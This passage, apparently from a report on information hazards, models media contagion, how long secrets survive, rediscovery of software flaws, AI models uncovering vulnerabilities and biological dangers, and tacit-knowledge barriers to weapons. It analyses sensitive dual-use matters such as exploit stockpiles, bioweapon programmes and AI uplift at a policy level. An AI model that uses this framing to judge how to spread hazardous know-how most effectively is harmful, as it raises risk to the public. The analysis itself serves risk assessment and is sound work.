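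The study did not test whether news coverage caused the clustering. Events close together in time were no closer geographically than other events, which is consistent with a national audience watching the same broadcasts. But a self-exciting model detects clustering whatever its cause. If some outside condition made killings more likely for a few weeks, the model would count the resulting cluster as contagion.

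### The dispute over mass killings

Lankford and Tomek's *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013* reanalysed the same 232 events and found no short-term contagion. It compared the real clusters with those in 500 simulations that randomised the dates, and compared killings that had received different amounts of public attention. King and Jacobson's *Random Acts of Violence* examined 323 mass killings from January 2006 to October 2016, which appeared to be spread evenly over time. Within categories such as family killings and public killings, the time since the last event did not seem to help predict when the next would occur.

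The original team replied in Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018), *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*. Lankford and Tomek had counted how many killings fell within 14 days of the previous one. Mass killings happen every 12.5 days on average, so most fall within that window by chance. The expected share is 69 per cent if the dates are random and 71 per cent under the contagion model, and the actual share was 71 per cent. Contagion would mainly change the timing within the 14 days, with more killings in the first few days and fewer after about a week than random dates would produce. A 14-day count combines the excess with the shortage, so it can't show either.

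This criticism is sound, and it matters because the effect is easy to miss. With the estimates for all mass killings, the rate just after an event rises by 0.28/13.3, or 0.021 a day, against an average of 0.08 a day. That is a temporary increase of about a quarter in something that happens 29 times a year.

However, showing that a test was weak doesn't establish the effect. The team also checked its contagion model against 102 killings that happened after the original data ended, and the model again described the gaps between events better than a constant rate did. But the model also allowed the background rate to drift, which may explain part of its advantage. Only 62 per cent of the new killings came within 14 days of the previous one, fewer than either theory had predicted, though the team considered the difference compatible with both.

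Other researchers have measured the coverage itself. *The Contagion of Mass Shootings* (Fox et al., 2021) found that mass public shootings since 2000 strongly increased news reporting but that reporting had little short-term effect on later shootings, and it ruled out strong self-excitation. An overview by the news site The Trace (2023) describes a study by Jetter and Walker that reached the opposite conclusion with a cleverer design. A shooting that coincides with a natural disaster gets less airtime on the evening news for reasons unconnected with the shooting, and Walker said that fewer shootings followed such gaps in coverage. The design works only if disasters have no other effect on potential shooters, which seems plausible but is hard to prove.

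More recent work has not settled the matter. *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (Diouane and Silver, 2026) fitted a self-exciting model to 200 shootings from 1966 to 2024, separating those in which the perpetrator died at the scene from those in which he survived. It estimates that each shooting with a surviving perpetrator triggers an average of 0.34 shootings in which the perpetrator dies, perhaps because trials keep survivors in the news. The interval runs from 0.09 to 0.81. However, the method assumed from the start that every such number lay between zero and one, so the interval could not have included zero, and its lower end is weaker evidence of an effect than it appears.

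Diouane and Silver call the evidence for short-term contagion mixed. They also describe research on killers who modelled themselves on a particular predecessor, which found that nearly 80 per cent attacked more than a year after their role model, with an average gap of about eight years. A model that detects only clustering within weeks would miss almost all of these attacks. So a short-term α near zero would be compatible with a good deal of imitation, and the absence of misuse in the month after an announcement is only weak evidence that the announcement was harmless.

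A modeller can defend any value from zero to about 0.3 for α, the short-term contagion of mass killings, and the choice makes a large difference. If α is proportional to coverage and editors halve the coverage, the total number of events falls by 18 per cent when α starts at 0.3, but by less than 3 per cent when it starts at 0.05.

Either value would need adjusting before anyone applied it to other hazards. A televised massacre is a far more powerful stimulus than an article about a lock, but opening a lock requires much less of the imitator. Techniques may also spread more readily than the decision to kill. Diouane and Silver list aircraft hijacking among the behaviours researchers have found to be contagious. *A theoretical analysis of complex armed conflicts* cites early and recent studies that found some terrorist techniques contagious.

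### News reports of suicide

Evidence on suicide is stronger, mainly because suicides are far more common than mass killings. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect* (Domaradzki, 2021) reviewed 108 papers and concluded that the vast majority support a causal link between media reports and later suicides. True stories about celebrities had the largest influence. An earlier review of 56 articles, *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention* (Sisask and Värnik, 2012), also found that most studies support an association, but it warned of reporting bias.

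*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of the better studies. In the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's death by suicide, suicides rose by 13 per cent (95 per cent interval 8 to 18). Where reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30 per cent (18 to 44). For general reporting on suicide, each additional article was associated with a 0.2 per cent change in suicides, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

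The last figure measures the effect of one article, typically over a single day, while the celebrity figures measure a wave of coverage over about a month, so the small last figure does not show that ordinary reports are harmless. The celebrity figures also do not fully separate the effect of publicity from that of grief at the death. The result on methods is the most useful one for someone who holds dangerous information, because nearly everyone who read those reports had already heard of the method, yet the reports still seem to have influenced what some of them did.

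*Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* (2024) models people who are already considering suicide separately from people who are not. After the death of the actor Robin Williams in 2014, the estimated rate at which publicity moved people in the first group to act roughly tripled, and the estimated rate at which it moved people from the second group into the first rose more than a thousandfold. Publicity can therefore lead more people to consider an act as well as prompt those already considering it, and an estimate for the lock would have to allow for both effects.

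If publicity does harm, restraint should reduce that harm. The classic test took place in Vienna. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention gave journalists guidelines and persuaded them to play down one kind of suicide that had become more frequent since 1984. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck (1998) found that suicides and attempts of this kind fell from 19 in the first half of that year to 3 in the second, and stayed low for years.

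A fall that large is very unlikely to be chance alone. But the campaign began after a rise, when some decline was likely anyway, and there was no comparison city. An earlier evaluation of the same guidelines found no significant association between clusters of deaths and media reports, which is some evidence against the theory that reports caused the clusters. The Viennese papers changed both how much they printed and how they wrote it, so the result cannot show which change mattered. It does show that editors can agree to restraint without a law and keep to it.

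### When suppression increases interest

The Viennese journalists went quiet without drawing attention to their silence. Authorities who suppress information publicly can draw more attention to it. Lewis and colleagues warn particularly about late attempts at secrecy, because a public dispute over whether a finding should have been published publicises the finding and shows potential misusers which approaches experts fear most. It also rewards anyone who wants notoriety.

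The best quantitative study of the effect is Hobbs and Roberts (2018). *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* examines what happened when the Chinese government blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Millions of users wanted to keep using Instagram, so they obtained software to get around the block, which also gave them access to everything else the government had censored. Many went on to join Twitter and Facebook, which had been blocked for years, and people who had shown no interest in politics began to read banned political pages.

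The mechanism depends on people losing something they already use. The study is therefore strong evidence against suddenly withdrawing popular information, but it is barely relevant to a group that has told nobody about a lock flaw, because nobody would be losing access to anything. A lock maker who ordered websites to delete a well-known video of the flaw would be much closer to the Chinese case.

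The well-known case of "Roko's basilisk" is weak evidence that suppressing an idea draws attention to it. In 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on the internet forum LessWrong that a future artificial intelligence might punish people who had known that it could exist and had not helped to create it. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, deleted the post and banned discussion of the idea for several years. The idea became famous, and journalists wrote about it largely because of the ban. It would probably have remained obscure if Yudkowsky had ignored it, though nobody can check. People remember failed attempts at suppression, such as this one and the ban on the book *Spycatcher*, but don't hear about those that succeed.

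### Estimating the effect of one more mention

Before drawing attention to a hazard that is already public, a holder should find out whether likely misusers already pay attention to it. Seized documents, court records and the conversations of the people concerned are better guides than the holder's own sense of what is obvious. If burglars already trade tips about a weakness in a lock, they will learn little from a public warning, and it may help building owners a great deal. If police have never seen the weakness exploited, the holder should not assume that burglars have considered and rejected it. The type of misuser also matters. Lewis and colleagues point out that a few sophisticated opponents will probably find an easy idea unaided, whereas many unsophisticated ones may never find it without help.

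The next thing to estimate is how much one mention adds to the coverage that exists. Suppose, with invented figures, that each article about the lock independently reaches 5 per cent of the thousand misusers. The first article brings the flaw to the notice of 50 people. After n articles, the share who have seen none is 0.95ⁿ, so the next one reaches 50 × 0.95ⁿ new people:

| Articles already published | Misusers whom the next article is the first to reach |
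|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 20 | 18 |
| 50 | 4 |
| 100 | fewer than 1 |

The fifty-first article does less than a tenth as much harm as the first. But the same people tend to see many of the articles, so a mention in a new place or another language can reach far more new readers than the table suggests. The table also treats every sighting after the first as harmless. Al-Zawahiri complained that his enemies had expressed their fears repeatedly, and if people act only after hearing something from several sources, the later articles may do more damage than the early ones. The speaker's standing also matters, because a defence secretary who repeats what a hundred bloggers have written shows that the government is worried, even though he adds no other information.

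Finally, the holder should ask whether the warning can leave out what makes the act attractive. Al-Zawahiri's message shows that one reader was attracted by how destructive the weapons were, how hard they were to defend against and how easy they were said to be to make. Most people whom a warning is meant to protect can protect themselves without hearing any of this. A notice to building owners can name the model of lock that needs an update and give a date, without adding that the flaw lets someone open any door in seconds or showing a film of it being done.

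Alarming details often persuade people to act, so leaving them out can make a warning less effective. Owners who read a bland notice may put off the update, and officials may refuse to fund a response to a danger that nobody will describe. Scientists who warned publicly about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. Where a few people control the remedy, the holder can give them the alarming details in private and publish only the instructions. If thousands of owners each have to be persuaded, the holder will have to raise some of the alarm publicly, and should then count the misusers it is likely to reach.

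## Estimating how long a secret will last

To judge what silence about the lock flaw achieves, the holder has to estimate how long it will last. The secret can end through independent discovery or through a leak. If each of these has a steady chance of happening, and neither affects the other, their rates add up:

S(t) = e^(−(d + l)t)

Here S(t) is the probability that the secret is still safe after t years, d is the yearly rate of independent discovery and l is the yearly rate of leaks. The secret lasts 1/(d + l) years on average.

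Suppose each of the twenty other groups has a 2 per cent chance of finding the lock flaw in any year, so d is 0.4. By the earlier calculation, about 50 people know in confidence. Suppose each has a 0.2 per cent chance a year of telling someone who will not keep it quiet, so l is 0.1. With these invented figures, d + l is 0.5 a year, and the secret lasts two years on average, with a 61 per cent chance of surviving the first. Lifetimes vary widely, with half of such secrets out within 17 months and 8 per cent lasting more than five years.

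Splitting the rate in two shows where effort would help most. Even if all 50 confidants were perfectly discreet, the secret's average life would rise only to two and a half years, because four-fifths of the danger comes from people the holder has never met. The formula also gives the chance that the secret will last long enough for a particular purpose. If the maker needs six months to prepare a repair, that chance is 78 per cent, though whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what defenders do with it.

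The holder also has to decide what counts as the end of the secret. If another group finds the flaw and tells only the maker, that doesn't help burglars. Counting every discovery as the end therefore makes silence look less useful than it is.

### How often people find the same thing

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that independent discovery is the normal course of science. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 discoveries that two or more people made separately. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and a couple had nine. About a fifth were made within a year of each other, but about a third were made ten or more years apart. Merton thought other people would have made many of the discoveries credited to one person if the first publication had not led them to stop.

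Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, showed in 1963 that chance alone could produce much of this pattern. If a thousand blindfolded people each reach for one of a thousand apples, about 368 apples get no hands, 368 get one, 184 get two and 61 get three. The ratio of doubles to triples is close to Merton's. But an apple would almost never get six or more hands, while eleven of Merton's discoveries had at least six discoverers, so some discoveries must be much easier to make than others.

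Merton's cases span centuries and cannot supply a yearly rate for a lock. Software flaws are a better guide because people record the dates.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a computer. A private group had built them between 2002 and 2016 from flaws that the software's makers did not know about. For the 127 exploits with usable dates, the flaw stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years (95 per cent interval 5.4 to 8.8) before somebody else found it and made it public. About half were still secret when the study ended, so the researchers had to extend the curve beyond their data. They used the exponential formula above because the rate of discovery looked roughly constant.

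A constant rate fits the data well but not perfectly. With an average life of 6.9 years, a quarter of the secrets would end within 2.0 years, but in the data a quarter had ended by 1.5. The match is closer for long-lived secrets, with a quarter predicted to last more than 9.6 years and a quarter lasting more than 9.5. More secrets end early than predicted probably because people find the easy flaws early, leaving the hard ones.

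If a holder is unsure of the rate, each year the secret lasts is evidence that the flaw is hard to find. Suppose the lock group thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 a year. The secret then has a 63 per cent chance of lasting the first year and, if it does, a 69 per cent chance of lasting the second.

Another measurement from the same study gets more attention. Ablon and Bogart imagined an organisation that clears dead exploits out of its stockpile once a year, and found that a median of 5.8 per cent had become public each time. An average life of 6.9 years, however, implies about 13 per cent a year. The two figures have different denominators, because the stockpile included flaws of uncertain status and flaws that programmers had accidentally removed while rewriting code, and the survival estimate left both out. The median is also barely affected by a few years in which unusually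 many flaws became public. The survival estimate is the better starting point for predicting how long a particular secret will last, though its omissions probably make it somewhat too short.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often different parties reported the same serious flaw to the people who maintain the software. Of 2,679 flaws, 340 (12.7 per cent) had at least one duplicate report. The share was 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser, 14.0 for Firefox and 21.9 for the Android phone system. It was only 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic, but that figure is based on two duplicates among 57 flaws, and the records were poor. Two teams found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but the project's own list credits only one of them.

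| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | 207 that a private group kept for its exploits | 2,679 that people reported for repair |
| What counts as rediscovery | Somebody else makes the flaw public | A second party reports it |
| Period of observation | Up to 14 years | Mostly from the first report to the repair |
| Result | 5.8% of a stockpile in a year, or about 13% from the survival estimate | 12.7% overall, from 3.5% to 21.9% by program |

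The survival estimate and the overall duplicate rate are similar partly by coincidence, because the periods of observation are so different. The results differ most for the first three months. Ablon and Bogart put rediscovery within 90 days below 1 per cent, while Herr and colleagues found 9.5 per cent for Chrome and 20.2 per cent for Android. Some of the gap must come from the choice of flaws, because people who sell exploits look for different weaknesses, often with different methods, from people who report bugs for a reward.

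Observation in the second study also ends early, because people gain little by reporting a flaw again once a repair is public. In Chrome, 6.9 per cent of flaws were reported a second time within a month. At that rate, 58 per cent would have been reported again within a year, but only about 10 per cent were. Perhaps the easy flaws had all been reported twice by then, or perhaps reports became rarer because repairs had come out. The study did not measure how long repairs took, so its data cannot separate these explanations. If repairs account for most of the drop, others would find an unrepaired flaw far more often than 12.7 per cent of the time.

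Both studies also miss discoveries that nobody announces. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a commentary on how American agencies decide whether to disclose the flaws they hold, points out that RAND, which published Ablon and Bogart's study, measured how often flaws become public. Critics of government secrecy worry more about foreign agencies that find a flaw and say nothing. An estimate for the lock would have the same gap. If a tenth of the thousand would-be intruders could find the flaw themselves, none of their successes would appear in a journal, and the holder would have to look for them in burglary reports.

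### Twenty groups may not be twenty chances

Adding up the twenty groups' rates assumes that each group searches independently, but researchers watch one another. When two well-known researchers kept finding flaws in a Microsoft security program, others could see that it was a good place to look, and Herr and colleagues concede that the finds this prompted are not strictly independent. They also had to lower their first estimates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. Many apparent duplicates in Chrome were repeated reports of the same flaw from one automatic testing system or one person.

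Dependence between groups can raise or lower the estimate. If the twenty lock groups all use the same few methods, they may amount to only five separate attempts. Then d is 0.1 instead of 0.4, and the secret lasts five years on average. But if a newly published technique for testing locks raises every group's chance tenfold, d rises to 4 and the average falls to three months. A constant rate averages over long quiet periods and short dangerous ones.

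The way the holder found the flaw is its one good clue to which period this is. If the group needed three years of work and a rare instrument, others are probably far behind. If a student found it in an afternoon with a tool that many people had just downloaded, a rate of 2 per cent a year is much too low.

### How often people who know let it out

Leaks are harder to measure than rediscovery because people who keep a secret successfully don't report it. David Robert Grimes made the best-known attempt in 2016, in a paper meant to test conspiracy theories. He assumed that each participant has the same small chance, p, of exposing the secret in a given year. The chance that at least one of N people does so is then 1 − (1 − p)^N, which he used as the yearly leak rate. *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016), an article on the Dutch website Kloptdatwel, explains that the model covers only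 leaks from inside, deliberate or accidental. It therefore estimates l but not d.

Readers soon found a mistake. On the journal's website nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, showed that the formula failed when the number of people who know falls over time. Grimes had multiplied the whole elapsed time by the leak rate at the end of it, when few participants were left. The chance that the secret had come out could therefore shrink as the years passed, which the commenter likened to dead patients springing back to life. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, adds up the changing rate instead:

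L(t) = 1 − e^(−∫(1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds)

L(t) is the chance of exposure by time t, N(s) is the number of people who know at time s, and the integral runs from 0 to t. The faulty and corrected methods can give very different results. Suppose the leak rate for the lock starts at 0.1 a year and halves every five years as confidants die or forget. The faulty method gives a 23 per cent chance of a leak within seven years and only 12 per cent within twenty, while the corrected method gives 36 and 49 per cent.

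Grimes's main results survived because they assumed a constant number of participants, but their inputs are weak. He had to guess how many people each imagined plot would need, and Grist's *Most conspiracy theories have one giant problem* lists guesses from 22,000 for a vaccine cover-up to 714,000 for a suppressed cancer cure. He took his values of p from three real scandals. Another commenter, Martin Robbins, objected that two of the scandals gave about 0.000005 a year and the third about 0.00025, which is about fifty times as high. For a secret shared by 50 people, the lower value implies a leak every 4,000 years and the higher value implies one every 80 years.

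The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had cautiously used the lowest. That was cautious for his purpose of showing that large conspiracies fail, because a low p makes them look easier to keep secret. For someone deciding whether to rely on a secret, using the lowest value is reckless. The invented rate of 0.2 per cent for the lock is eight times even the higher value, which is defensible because a quiet word to an untrustworthy friend counts as a leak here, whereas Grimes counted only public exposure.

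Ablon and Bogart's data are weak evidence that secrets known to more people become public sooner. The private group had bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, and seven of those became public, after an average of just under a year and a half. But that average excludes any that stayed secret, so it is not comparable with the 6.9-year figure. The flaws that outsiders found and sold may also have been easier to find.

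A rate per person also doesn't account for theft. A group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools taken from the American National Security Agency, and a flaw that those tools exploited later made the WannaCry worm possible. A single breach exposed many secrets at once, however discreet the people who knew them had been. Anyone who stores information about several hazards in one place should therefore expect a theft to expose all of it.

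The legal scholar Peter Swire argued in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015) that intelligence agencies should expect their secrets to last less and less time, because copying a vast archive has become trivial and some of the technical staff who look after it are hostile to secrecy. He used "half-life" more loosely than the survival formula does, where it means 0.69 divided by the total rate, or about 17 months for the lock. His argument is a good reason not to estimate p from scandals that date from when records were kept on paper, but it doesn't provide a new value.

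### When silence gives the secret away

The holder's silence can affect how fast others discover the secret, which the model has so far ignored. This happened in 1942. Two years earlier, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had helped to discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. While serving in the air force, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded, and found no response. American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission after some physicists campaigned for secrecy, and the leading researchers in the field no longer appeared in them. Flerov concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

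His letter was probably not decisive. Soviet intelligence already had British reports that a bomb was feasible, and the programme grew slowly. But his inference was correct, and he had made it from material available in a library.

Silence is informative when people expected to hear something. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the lock group has found a serious flaw. The group ordinarily misses the main conference one year in five, but after such a find it would miss it nine times in ten. If the group fails to appear, the rival's estimate should rise from 10 per cent to 33 per cent. If the group ordinarily missed every other conference, the estimate would rise only to 17 per cent. A group that routinely holds back some harmless work, or keeps publishing on neighbouring subjects, gives rivals less evidence that it has found something.

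A clue of this kind raises d. If it leads five of the twenty groups to examine this lock, and so triples their chance of finding the flaw, the total rate rises from 0.5 to 0.7 a year. The secret's average life then falls from 24 months to 17, so the holder's caution would have shortened it by seven months.

### AI systems as discoverers

Automated tools were finding software flaws before today's AI systems existed. Google's ClusterFuzz, the testing system responsible for the duplicates in the Chrome records, feeds programs junk data until they crash. When ClusterFuzz and an outsider find the same flaw, Herr and colleagues count two separate discoveries, because malicious groups can use similar tools.

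Language models have extended this to flaws that require some understanding of the code. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 model on a flaw in the Linux operating system that he had already found by hand. The model found the flaw in 8 of 100 attempts when he gave it only the relevant part of the code. When he gave it several times as much code, it found the flaw in only 1 of 100, although it also found a similar flaw that he had not known about. At 8 per cent an attempt, nine attempts are enough for an even chance of success, while at 1 per cent it takes 69. A machine can easily make that many attempts, but somebody has to sort the correct reports from a larger number of false alarms.

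The difference between those two rates comes from knowing where to look. A biology study, *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025), found something similar. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Esvelt had helped write a report on the dangers of mirror life, the hypothetical organisms mentioned earlier. Before the report came out, he tested whether AI models could identify the danger for themselves.

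Twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew of the report, had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released a mirror bacterium. Ten could use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the web, and two could use only the web. Out of 100, the group with Sonnet averaged 28 and the web-only group averaged 43, but the difference was not significant. An old magazine article scored 36. Esvelt then questioned Sonnet and a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, himself, trying not to give them hints. Sonnet scored 80 and Haiku scored 5.

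So Sonnet could reason its way to the danger when someone who already knew the answer asked the questions, but it did not lead newcomers there. This evidence is weak because the comparison group had only two people, Claude itself did the grading, and Esvelt could not be sure that his questions contained no hints. Both models also date from 2024, and developers have since released far more capable ones, so the newcomers' failure is little evidence of what a biologist could do with a current system. Repeating the test would not settle this, because the report is now public and newer models may have learned from it. Esvelt suggests that developers invite biologists who privately know of other dangers to question each new model in secure conditions. This would show how close a secret is to being discovered, but it would also reveal the secret's existence to a few more people.

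His result applies to leaks as well as to discovery. If a model can supply the reasoning once somebody tells it where to look, a confidant's vague remark about where the danger lies may now be enough to do harm, and people are much less careful with vague remarks than with details.

For the lock, suppose AI speeds up independent discovery and leaves the leak rate of 0.1 alone:

| Speed of independent discovery | Total rate per year | Average life of the secret | Chance of lasting one year |
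|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.5 | 2 years | 61% |
| Three times as fast | 1.3 | 9 months | 27% |
| Ten times as fast | 4.1 | 3 months | 2% |

In the last row, perfect discretion among the 50 confidants would add about two days.

AI probably would not expose secrets at a steady rate. Groups that use the same model tend to find and miss the same things, so a flaw may be safe from all of them until a better model comes out, and then all of them could find it in the same week. Suppose developers release four important models a year and each has a 15 per cent chance of exposing the lock flaw. Added to the original rate of 0.5, this cuts the secret's chance of lasting a year from 61 per cent to 32 per cent, with most of the added danger falling just after a release. A holder should try the newest models on the problem, provided it can do so without revealing the flaw to the company that runs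 them. If a model finds the flaw from an innocent question, the secret will not last much longer.

### "Someone else will publish"

Researchers who expect a secret to come out soon often conclude that they may as well publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe think this expectation should play no part in the decision, and that researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

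In the lock example, the rate of 0.4 a year assumes that every group that finds the flaw will publish it. If only a quarter would, the rate falls to 0.1, and the secret lasts five years on average instead of two. If none would, it could last nearly ten, until somebody leaks it. Each group may cite the two-year figure as its reason to publish, but the figure is that low only because the groups expect one another to publish.

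In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a system that generates text, for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, and that holding the model back was therefore futile. Their work was evidence of how easily skilled people could rebuild the system, but not that unskilled people would have obtained it anyway. By publishing their version, the students made it available to people without the skill to build one.

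Shevlane and Dafoe's rule is good for a field choosing its habits, but too strict for some individual decisions. If a rival's paper on the lock is already at the printer, the group cannot keep the secret and should plan for the paper's publication. Merely suspecting that a rival would publish is different, because the rival may be deciding whether to publish based on the same suspicion about everyone else.

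The rule also applies only to publication by other researchers. Shevlane and Dafoe still count the chance that misusers will find the information themselves, and they are right to, since no agreement among researchers can prevent it. But a group that expects burglars to find the flaw within months has a reason to get the locks repaired quickly, which only requires telling the maker.

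## Judging who could use the information

A burglar who hears about a lock flaw gains nothing if he cannot follow the explanation, and little if he would soon have found the flaw himself. Shevlane and Dafoe infer that publication most helps people who can apply a finding but could not have made it. They call this middle range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

Suppose 10 of the thousand would-be intruders could find the flaw themselves, 150 could use it only if somebody told them, and 840 could not use it at all. Even if all thousand read the paper, only 160 could open the lock, up from 10 before publication. Publication also saves the ten the time they would have spent searching, which depends on the rate of independent discovery.

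### What widens the middle zone

The lower edge of the zone depends on absorption capacity, the ability to understand information and turn it into a working result. Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether misusers would come across and understand the research, and how much money, equipment and other knowledge they would still need. They also ask whether misusers could use defensive knowledge to cause harm. For example, a burglar could study the published design of a tamper alarm to learn what sets it off.

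People who can use a technical paper are more likely to read one. Suppose the paper on the lock reaches 200 of the thousand misusers. If readers were a random sample, they would include 30 of the 150 in the middle group. If they are mostly people who follow such research, they might include 120. In the formula for expected harm, *a* can therefore be several times higher than the share of able people among all misusers.

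Ready-made tools move the lower edge furthest. Suppose, again with invented figures, that working code would let another 300 people in, and that a finished tool would let in 400 more:

| What the group publishes | Misusers who can open the lock | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A paper describing the flaw | 160 | 150 |
| The paper and working code | 460 | 450 |
| The paper and a finished tool | 860 | 850 |

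The tool makes the middle group more than five times as large. It does little for the 160 people who could manage with the paper alone, because they can write their own tool. Shevlane and Dafoe draw the same distinction for AI research. A strong scientific insight matters most to skilled people who could not quite have reached it themselves, and code matters most to less skilled people. A trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system, matter most to people who cannot afford to train a model.

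A group that publishes the paper but withholds the tool limits how many people it helps, though perhaps not for long. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that a paper often prompts others to do the work that makes it easier to apply. If a hobbyist turns the paper into a tool six months later, the group's decision to publish will still have added 850 people to those who could use the information.

The zone's upper edge also moves. If only a few of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, no misuser would have made it alone, so the zone extends to the most capable misusers. For the lock, this would raise the number of misusers added from 150 to 160. The difference matters much more for a hazard whose most capable misusers are governments, because one government can do more harm than many burglars.

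### The hardest missing piece

Many harmful projects need several pieces of information. Lewis and colleagues argue that the piece that is hardest to discover carries the greatest hazard. To see why, suppose that a misuser obtains each piece *i* with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The chance that he obtains all of them is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Publishing a piece raises its probability to 1, which multiplies P by 1/pᵢ. Suppose a project needs two easy pieces, each with a probability of 50 per cent, and a hard piece with a probability of 1 per cent. P is then 0.25 per cent. Publishing an easy piece raises P to 0.5 per cent, and publishing the hard one raises it to 25 per cent. If the project also needs a second hard piece with a probability of 1 per cent, publishing the first still multiplies P by 100, but only from 0.0025 per cent to 0.25 per cent. Lewis and colleagues therefore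 consider a piece less hazardous when more of the other pieces are unknown.

Skills are rarely independent, however, because someone who can do the hardest part can usually do the rest. Suppose that opening the lock takes knowledge of the flaw and a device that sends the right signals. Ten people could find the flaw, and all of them are among the 160 who could build the device. If a company sells hobbyists an easy general-purpose kit for making such devices while the flaw is secret, still only those ten people can open the lock. If the group publishes the flaw and no kit exists, 160 people can open it. If both are available, 860 can. The kit therefore adds 700 people if it comes out after the flaw, and the flaw adds 850 if it comes out after the kit.

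A reviewer who considered only what was public on the day would approve the kit, and that judgement would be correct for that day. The group should therefore ask which other pieces are likely to appear soon, and how hard the remaining pieces are for the misusers it has in mind. Lewis and colleagues note that the hardest piece may be a broadly useful technique or a practical knack rather than an experimental result. They add that information is especially hazardous when it can substitute for something misusers lack, such as money.

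Lewis and colleagues judged that a group without state backing would need considerable sophistication to turn the withheld botulinum sequence into a weapon. If so, obtaining the sequence was probably not the hardest part of making the weapon.

### Can people work from written instructions?

If the hardest part is a skill, publishing everything else may add few people who could use the information. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice or personal contact and find hard to write down. There is good historical evidence that tacit knowledge matters, but one famous experiment seems to show otherwise.

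Between 1964 and 1967 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment. It hired physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to design a nuclear bomb from unclassified sources. They chose the harder of the two known approaches, and after about three person-years of work they produced a design that the laboratory's experts judged credible.

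The experiment is strong evidence that secrecy about the basic design would not stop a country with trained physicists. But the participants came from the middle zone, and the laboratory helped them. When they wanted to know how a test would turn out, they described it on paper and specialists told them the result. They also didn't build anything, whereas a real programme would have had to obtain the nuclear material, which is generally harder than designing the weapon, and then make the parts work.

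In 1970 a Canadian laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, and several British laboratories tried to copy it. The sociologist Harry Collins studied their attempts and reported in 1974 that he had found nobody who succeeded from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had dealt with someone who had built a working laser, and contact with a go-between who had only read about it was not enough. Some of what they needed to know was simple. For example, the length of certain wires mattered, but the early builders had not known to mention it.

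Once somebody has noticed that the wires matter, anyone can write that down. Collins's study therefore shows that the first published description of a device tends to be incomplete, but not that later descriptions must be. The British teams could also telephone people who knew the answer, so they had little reason to keep working from the paper alone, and some might have succeeded if they had. Similarly, almost nobody learned Feynman diagrams from articles alone, but more people might have done so if they had had nobody to ask.

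Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi took the argument further in 1995, after interviewing American weapons designers. They held that designing nuclear weapons depends on judgement that newcomers acquire from older colleagues and from tests. If a generation passed without that experience, later designers would have to reinvent much of the work, even if they had the documents. They pointed out that later nuclear programmes did not go much faster than the first, though much more was known by then. The Soviet Union had detailed reports from its spies in 1945 but did not test a bomb until 1949. Some British scientists had worked on the American bomb, but Britain did not test its own until 1952.

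These dates are weaker evidence than they look, because both countries also had to find uranium and build reactors, which would have taken years however well their scientists understood the design. The interviews are better evidence, although designers facing a ban on testing had reason to describe their judgement as irreplaceable.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the case for biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which compares the large Soviet and American programmes with smaller ones, including those of Iraq and the cult Aum Shinrikyo. She found that the necessary skills belonged to teams and were easily lost when people moved. When Soviet planners set up production at a new site, they had to send experienced staff because written procedures were not enough. Secrecy added to the problem by preventing people from discussing their work and learning from one another's mistakes. Aum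 had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone.

Her cases show that organisations with information, money and intent can still fail. They cannot show how much of the failure was due to missing skill, since badly run organisations also fail at things they know how to do. They also predate much of today's equipment and training material. Lewis and colleagues, who cite her, think unwritten know-how may be an important barrier to misuse but doubt the barrier will last as science becomes more accessible.

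In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity specialists already rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Writing for SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, they object to treating all practical skill as one barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole protocol in the right order takes weeks to months, they estimate, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They claim that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

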